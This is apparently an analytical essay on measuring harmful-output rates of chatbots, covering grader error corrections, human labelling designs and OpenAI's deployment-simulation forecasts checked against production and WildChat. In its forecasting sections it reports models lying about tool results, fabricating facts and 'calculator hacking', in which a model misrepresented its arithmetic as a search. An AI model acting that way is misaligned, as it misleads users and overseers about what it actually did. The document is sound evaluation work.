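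Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a harmless answer once may get a harmful one the next time. The harmful-output rate is based on the answers that users received. If the running example's month were repeated with identical prompts, the count of 2,900 harmful outputs would vary with a standard deviation of at most 54, or 0.005 percentage points. That variation is negligible for an estimate of the monthly rate, but the randomness makes one harmless answer weak evidence that a prompt is safe.

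In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 plainly harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the model gave 10,000 random answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. An automatic grader labelled the answers, and some of the increase may come from its mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, it would produce about one false flag per request on average.

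Even 10,000 answers give only a rough estimate of a small probability. If ten are harmful, the estimated rate is 0.1%, with an exact interval from 0.048% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues therefore sampled from a version of the model altered to misbehave more often. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This is the same idea as weighting a log, except that both probabilities are known. With 1,000 answers per request, the results generally agreed with those from 10,000 answers by the original model. The method needs access to the model's weights, so most outsiders cannot use it on a commercial chatbot.

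The probabilities were also very sensitive to wording. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million. Among 25 paraphrases of that request, the highest estimate was 19%. An estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how a model handles the subject.

Regenerating several answers to each logged prompt can narrow the interval, depending on how harm is spread across prompts. If every sensitive prompt in the running example has a 2% chance of a harmful answer and every everyday prompt has a 0.1% chance, ten answers per prompt would cut the standard error from 0.066 to 0.021 percentage points. If instead a few prompts always produce harm and the rest never do, the extra answers do not reduce the standard error. One answer per prompt is not enough to tell these cases apart. Regenerating answers also does not change who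 chose to share.

### When most flags are false

A grader's sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it leaves unflagged. Suppose the true rate is 0.1%, sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 99.5%. The apparent rate is

0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.005 = 0.59%,

nearly six times the true rate. About 85% of the flagged outputs are harmless. Collecting more data would not remove this bias.

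If a is the apparent rate, the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening, recovers the true one:

p = (a + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here the correction gives (0.00590 − 0.005)/0.895 = 0.1%. If the analyst assumes a specificity of 99.4%, the corrected rate is −0.01%, and at 99.6% it is 0.21%. An error of 0.1 percentage points in specificity therefore shifts the estimate by about 0.11 percentage points, slightly more than the harm rate itself. Sensitivity matters much less, since assuming 80% instead of 90% raises the estimate only to 0.11%.

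In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates for one film catalogue fell below zero because specificity was estimated from three labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero, which avoids impossible rates but can make a harm look absent when the grader cannot measure it. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader that misses most failures and flagged nothing in one batch. It concludes that a flag rate of 0% cannot bound the true rate without independent human labels.

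### Correcting with human labels

Analysts usually estimate the two error rates from a subset of outputs that people have also labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include the resulting uncertainty in the interval. With n graded outputs, and m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful ones in the human-labelled subset, the variance is approximately

[a(1 − a)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²,

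where Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. Their intervals, which also include a small-sample adjustment, had about 95% coverage in simulations. But the true values they tested rose in steps of five percentage points, so none fell in the range between 0% and 5% where most severe harms lie.

Prediction-powered inference subtracts the grader's average error in the human-labelled subset from the apparent rate, so it doesn't require estimates of sensitivity and specificity. A refinement, PPI++, starts from the human-labelled rate and adjusts it by λ times the difference between the grader's flag rates in the two samples, choosing λ to minimise the variance. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that both have a smaller large-sample variance than Rogan–Gladen when the subset is drawn at random.

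Multiple imputation treats the true label as missing wherever nobody has checked the grader. Shaw and Shepherd (2026), in *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates*, describe this approach for health records, where the imputation model predicts the true value from the error-prone one and other recorded features. *Measurement error as a missing data problem* (2019) notes that such a model can let the errors depend on other variables, so it could account for a grader that is less reliable on some topics than others.

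The table compares the methods for the grader above, with 10,000 human labels and an unlimited number of graded outputs. The standard errors come from the large-sample formulas and assume a random subset.

| Method | What it requires of the human-labelled subset | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | A random draw from the traffic | 0.032 |
| Rogan–Gladen | The same sensitivity and specificity as in the traffic; the harmful share may differ | 0.079 |
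| Prediction-powered inference | A random draw | 0.071 |
| PPI++ | A random draw | 0.029 |
| Multiple imputation | Selection that depends only on recorded data, and a correct imputation model | 0.029 |

For a harm this rare, two of the corrections are less precise than using the 10,000 human labels alone. The best corrections are only slightly more precise than the labels, because the grader's flags include more false positives than true positives. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking that sensitivity plus specificity minus one is large enough before trusting a correction. That check is sensible for common outcomes but insufficient for rare ones, since this grader scores 0.895 and correcting for its errors still barely helps at best.

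Rogan–Gladen's one real advantage, as Lee and colleagues show, is that it remains valid when the subset and the traffic contain different shares of harmful outputs, a mismatch that biases prediction-powered inference. An evaluator can therefore add known harmful outputs from a red-team collection to measure the grader's sensitivity. Harmless examples from that collection are less suitable, because the grader probably makes more false positives on them than on ordinary traffic such as recipes and spreadsheets.

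*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) shows how much a grader's false positive rate can vary with the text. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of non-toxic news comments without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. Replies deep in a thread address people more often, so toxicity in the grader's labels rose by 0.93 percentage points per level of reply, while human labels showed a slight fall. Correcting the grader's labels with its overall error rates increased the false rise to 2.02 points. Fiedler found that reusing one set of error rates for two models can also mislead, and in one comparison it reversed the apparent order of their accuracy.

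### Choosing which outputs people check

People can label flagged outputs at a higher rate if the analyst knows the sampling probabilities and weights the labels accordingly. With 5,000 labels for flagged outputs and 5,000 for unflagged ones, the standard error in the example falls from 0.032 to 0.014 percentage points. Yue and Vance use a more elaborate version that chooses comments partly by the grader's scores. Their intervals kept about 95% coverage with 250 or more labels.

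This design can still fail when harmful outputs are rare. Only one unflagged output in 10,000 is harmful, so 60% of audits that sample 5,000 unflagged outputs would find no harmful ones. The estimate would then be about 0.09%, with a normal interval from 0.084% to 0.096%, which excludes the true rate of 0.1%. Applying the rule of three to the unflagged outputs raises the upper limit to about 0.15%.

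Multiple imputation has the same problem if the model always imputes harm at the best-fitting rate, which is zero for unflagged outputs. If the analyst instead draws the rate for each imputation, using the common prior described above, the draws average 0.01% and sometimes exceed 0.05%, so B reflects the possibility of missed harm. Running an AI grader several times on each output does not replace these draws, because every run can repeat the same mistake. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that only one of the methods it compares, a conventional statistical one, draws its model's parameters as proper imputation requires.

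Sometimes the human-labelled subset is also self-selected, for example when users let reviewers read only certain conversations. Shen, Isenberg and colleagues (2025) faced this problem with dementia in *Integrating Misclassified EHR Outcomes with Validated Outcomes from a Non-probability Sample*. A definitive diagnosis required a brain autopsy that patients had consented to before death. They weighted the autopsied patients by their estimated chance of inclusion and used them to correct the clinical diagnoses of everyone else. This requires a correct model of consent, selection that is ignorable given the recorded features, and diagnostic errors that do not vary with those features. A chat log labelled this way needs two propensity models, one for entering the log and one for human review, and an error in either can bias the estimated rate.

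## Comparisons with known rates

Researchers who simulate a population know its true rate because they set it. With real self-selected data, we can test an estimate only where someone has measured the rate by a better method. For harmful chatbot outputs, the main case is OpenAI's comparison of its own production data with WildChat.

### WildChat against production traffic

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. They cut off a past conversation after one of the user's messages and have a new model write the next response. A grader labels the responses, and the share labeled harmful is the forecast of the new model's harmful-output rate after release. The conversations normally come from the previous model's traffic. To see whether outsiders could use the method, the researchers also ran it on 100,000 random conversations from WildChat, the opt-in log from 2023 and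 2024. They replaced the last response in each conversation with one from GPT-5.1, then repeated this with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

Error here is the larger of the forecast and the production rate divided by the smaller, so forecasts of half and twice the production rate both have an error of 2. The average error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent production data. Forecasts based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less only 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

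In their companion post, Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within 1.04 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 11) of the production rate. Errors were about 37 times as large in six categories they associate with agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools), such as lying about what a tool returned. The 19 categories and five models gave about 95 forecasts, so only about five can have missed by more than a factor of 11. Those few must have missed by a factor of more than 100 on average to produce the 37-fold difference.

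Poor overlap probably explains much of this. WildChat's conversations are short and mostly involve no tools, so the situations in which these failures arise had almost no chance of entering the log. But calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 did arithmetic with its browser tool while presenting this as a search, appeared in WildChat at a rate similar to that in production.

The paper and the post give different numbers partly because they cover different models, which is the reason Sheahan and Carroll give. The paper's WildChat analysis covers three models, and the post adds GPT-5 and the older o3. The post's list of categories also includes biological risk and leaves out sexual content involving minors. For the misalignment categories, such as fabricating facts or concealing uncertainty, the average error is 2.5 in the paper and 3.6 in the post.

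The headline figures also measure different things, since the paper reports an average error and the post reports the 95th percentile. If the errors followed a normal curve on a log scale with an average of 2.44, about 95% of them would be below 9, so the two figures are roughly compatible.

### The interval these errors imply

If 100 of 100,000 regenerated WildChat responses are harmful, the estimated rate is 0.1%, and the usual binomial interval runs from about 0.08% to 0.12%. An interval that extends by a factor of 11 each way runs from 0.009% to 1.1%. On a log scale, that is about 12 times as wide as the binomial interval.

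If the errors are normal on that scale, the binomial interval would contain the production rate only about 13% of the time. Sampling would account for less than 1% of the average squared error, so regenerating a million conversations instead of 100,000 would barely improve the estimate.

The factor of 11 is only a rough guide for any one category, because it pools common failures with very rare ones. A failure with a rate of 0.005% would appear about five times in 100,000 conversations, so chance alone could make the estimate wrong by a factor of two or three. The interval may therefore need to be narrower than the pooled figure suggests for a common conversational failure, and much wider for an agentic failure.

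Binomial intervals also do badly with recent production data. Williams and colleagues fixed forecasts for GPT-5.4 in 20 categories before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes, although they revised the forecasts after the model's release. They publish the forecast and production rates but not coverage. If each forecast used all of the roughly 200,000 sampled GPT-5.2 conversations, the exact 95% binomial interval contains the production rate in only 11 of the 20 categories (55%), even though the conversations were a large random sample of the same company's traffic, labelled by the same grader.

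The simplest alternative, using GPT-5.2's production rates as the forecast for GPT-5.4, did about as well as the simulation, with an average error of 1.80 on a log scale compared with 1.75. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat this baseline, but their test did not support the prediction. The simulation was more useful where rates changed substantially, giving the better forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. These results suggest that, for an outsider, a developer's published rate for its last model could be more informative than a new analysis of WildChat.

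### What weighting could have changed

OpenAI's researchers applied no propensity weights to WildChat, so every conversation counted equally. Their study shows how closely estimates from an unweighted log match production rates once a current model has rewritten the responses. It does not show whether weighting by topic, language or length would bring the estimates closer.

The results suggest a limit to what weighting could achieve. Ideal weights would make WildChat's mix of conversations match recent traffic, but forecasts from actual recent traffic still had an average error of 1.75. Reducing the error from 2.44 to 1.75 would remove a little over a third of it on a log scale.

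Much of the remaining error comes from differences between the simulation and the live product, such as a browser tool that behaves differently, which weighting cannot correct. To separate this error from error due to the mix of conversations, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate responses in its own traffic, where the mix was already right. The worst GPT-5.4 forecast, for calculator hacking, was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses when the production rate was 35.2, a 21-fold underestimate. Without the differences in environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

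The production benchmark leaves out some users and products, as described earlier, and covers only the "Thinking" versions of the models. Weighting WildChat to match all of ChatGPT's users could therefore move an estimate away from the benchmark while making it more accurate for the whole service.

The comparison is also a weak test of the grader, because OpenAI used the same one for the forecasts and the production rates. If it flagged harmless responses equally often in both, the two rates could agree closely and both be too high. Outside researchers can also give a grader less information, since they usually cannot see a model's private reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid that reasoning from the grader, the average WildChat error for misalignment categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

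### Prompts chosen because models fail on them

Failure rates on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts are not meant to represent ordinary traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) presents the scores of earlier models as "intended to shed light on relative performance". So even if the prompts give the wrong failure rate, they should show whether a new model is better or worse than earlier ones.

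Williams and colleagues tested this on nine categories of disallowed content over three releases. In 13 cases, the production rate rose or fell by at least a factor of 1.5. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of them (92%), and the Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%).

The 54% slightly understates how well the prompts predicted changes. Three of their six misses were for extremism, where no model failed on any of the prompts, so the test predicted no change. Without extremism, the prompts were right in seven of ten cases and the simulation in nine. With small changes included, the prompts were right in 16 of 27 cases and the simulation in 20. The simulation was more reliable in each comparison, but there are few cases, and several come from the same release.

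The prompts are much less useful for estimating levels. GPT-5.1 gave disallowed sexual content on 6.6% of the relevant prompts and in 0.053% of production responses, a ratio of about 125. For self-harm, the rates were 7.2% and 0.0055%, a ratio of about 1,300. The ratio also varies by model. For hateful content, it fell from about 1,000 for GPT-5 to about 120 for GPT-5.2.

An analyst therefore cannot divide the failure rate by a fixed number. Williams and colleagues used the three earlier models to fit a separate relationship for each category, then forecast GPT-5.4's rates from these fits. For non-violent wrongdoing, the fit forecast 0.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the simulation forecast 12.0. The production rate was 11.4. The simulation's forecast was better in six of the nine categories. The researchers corrected a mistake in the fit after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat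 this result as confirmatory.

### Crash injuries and vaccinations

The AI comparisons used no weights, so evidence on weighted estimates has to come from other fields. Rafei and colleagues weighted a trauma-centre sample to match a national crash survey. For head and chest injuries, weighting alone did worse than no adjustment. It also gave some of the widest intervals. Their doubly robust estimates generally moved towards the survey's figures, and the least biased used a flexible curve to relate injuries to the estimated inclusion probability.

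Lack of overlap is a likely reason that weighting failed. Some people in the national survey had very low estimated chances of entering the trauma-centre sample, so the sample contained few people like them, and those few received very large weights. In the survey, the recorded covariates also predicted head and chest injuries better than other injuries. This may have increased the error, because weighting a covariate incorrectly biases the estimate more when that covariate strongly predicts the outcome. With a single dataset, we cannot confirm either explanation.

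Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (2021), compared three weighted surveys with official records of how many American adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. Two were very large. One went to a random sample of Facebook users, and the other, run by the Census Bureau, went to a random sample of households by text message and email. In both, people decided for themselves whether to answer.

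| Survey | Responses per wave | Overestimate by May 2021 | Did the 95% intervals contain the official rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points | Almost no chance |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 | 14 points | In very few waves |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 | 4.2 points | In 10 of 11 waves |

For rates near 50%, the Facebook survey's interval extended only about 0.2 percentage points on either side of the estimate, even after allowing for uneven weights. Its error in May was about 70 times that margin. In April, the survey was no more accurate than a random sample of ten people.

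Better weighting variables would have removed only part of the error. The Facebook survey did not weight by education or race, and people without a college degree were underrepresented by nearly 20 points. But the Census survey weighted by both and still overestimated vaccination by 14 points. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one March wave of the Axios–Ipsos survey using only age and gender, the Facebook survey's main weighting variables. The reweighted estimate was 2 points too high, while the Facebook survey's was 11 points too high. Recruitment therefore mattered more than weighting. Axios–Ipsos drew on a panel recruited by post from a list of addresses, and it gave tablets and internet access to members who lacked them.

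A small sample does not guarantee an honest interval, since two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys also missed the official rate. Both large surveys overstated how fast vaccination was rising, so it is not safe to assume that a survey's bias is stable and will cancel when comparing two periods.

### Intervals calibrated on past errors

An analyst can use the errors from several past comparisons to set the width of the next interval. If there are n past errors and the next one is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1, the chance that it is no larger than the largest past error is n/(n + 1). The analyst therefore needs at least 19 past comparisons to reach 95%.

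OpenAI's published rates can be used to test this rule. They provide 18 forecasts of disallowed content for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, each based on the previous model's traffic. The largest error was a factor of 4.0, for violent wrongdoing with GPT-5.2. The table applies that factor to some of the later GPT-5.4 forecasts and compares the resulting ranges with binomial intervals, again assuming 200,000 conversations. All rates are per 100,000 responses.

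| Category | Forecast | Binomial interval | Fourfold interval | Production rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 11–23 | 4–64 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 19–33 | 6–100 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 29–46 | 9–146 | 63.4 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 179–218 | 50–793 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 112–144 | 32–509 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 0.3–4.4 | 0.4–6.8 | 35.2 |

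The fourfold interval contains the production rate in 19 of the 20 categories, compared with 11 for the binomial interval. The fourfold interval misses only calculator hacking, which depends on a tool, unlike the categories that supplied the past errors. One release is a small test, and 18 errors from two models provide less evidence than 18 independent errors would. Five of the nine GPT-5.2 forecasts were too low by nearly a factor of two or more, which suggests a shared cause.

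Observed errors are a better basis for the interval's width than a normal curve. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error factor of 1.5 over three releases, with worst errors that can be roughly ten times larger. If errors followed a normal curve on the log scale with that median, 95% would be below a factor of about 3.2, and a factor of 15 or more would occur about once in 150,000 forecasts.

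Past errors were much less useful for correcting the estimate itself. The simulation underestimated harassment in all three releases, by factors of 1.8, 1.9 and 1.7. Multiplying the GPT-5.4 forecast by the average of the first two factors would have given 68 per 100,000, much closer to the production rate of 63.4. But the same method would have turned an exact forecast for violent wrongdoing into one more than twice the production rate. Across the nine disallowed-content categories, the correction would have improved four forecasts and worsened five.

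Past errors can also widen an interval from Rubin's rules. On the log scale, the total variance becomes

V + E²,

where V is the pooled variance of the log rate and E² is the average squared log error in past comparisons. Past errors already contain sampling error, so the analyst should subtract the average sampling variance of those comparisons from E². In the running example, V is about 0.05. If comparisons at similar services gave E = 0.5, meaning typical errors of a factor of 1.6, the interval would widen from 0.16%–0.42% to about 0.10%–0.85%.

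Whether past errors transfer depends partly on whether the analyst expresses them as differences or ratios. The vaccine surveys were off by only a few points in January 2021, so an allowance based on those differences would have been far too small by May. As Bradley and colleagues point out, the error can grow this way even if each group's likelihood of responding stays the same. If vaccinated people were always twice as likely to answer as unvaccinated people, the survey would be 4.5 points too high when 5% of adults were vaccinated and about 17 points too high when half were, but the odds would be too high by a factor of two both times. Ratios are also more natural than differences for harmful-output rates, which can differ a thousandfold between categories.

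Past errors also apply only to estimates made with the same procedure. Errors from regenerated WildChat responses do not apply to the log's original responses, user reports or a weighted log, because each has different sources of bias. A new tool or a change in how people use the product can also make new errors larger than past ones, as calculator hacking did here. As WildChat ages, its errors may be larger for future models than for the GPT-5 series.

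It is also unclear whether the errors apply to other companies' models. WildChat's users were talking to OpenAI's models, and Williams and colleagues say the log may predict those models better than others. Sheahan and Carroll used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four developers. For the 11 models that also appeared in results from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, the two rankings were almost identical. But Petri uses invented scenarios, so this agreement does not test whether either method estimates rates accurately. Testing that would require production rates from the other three developers.
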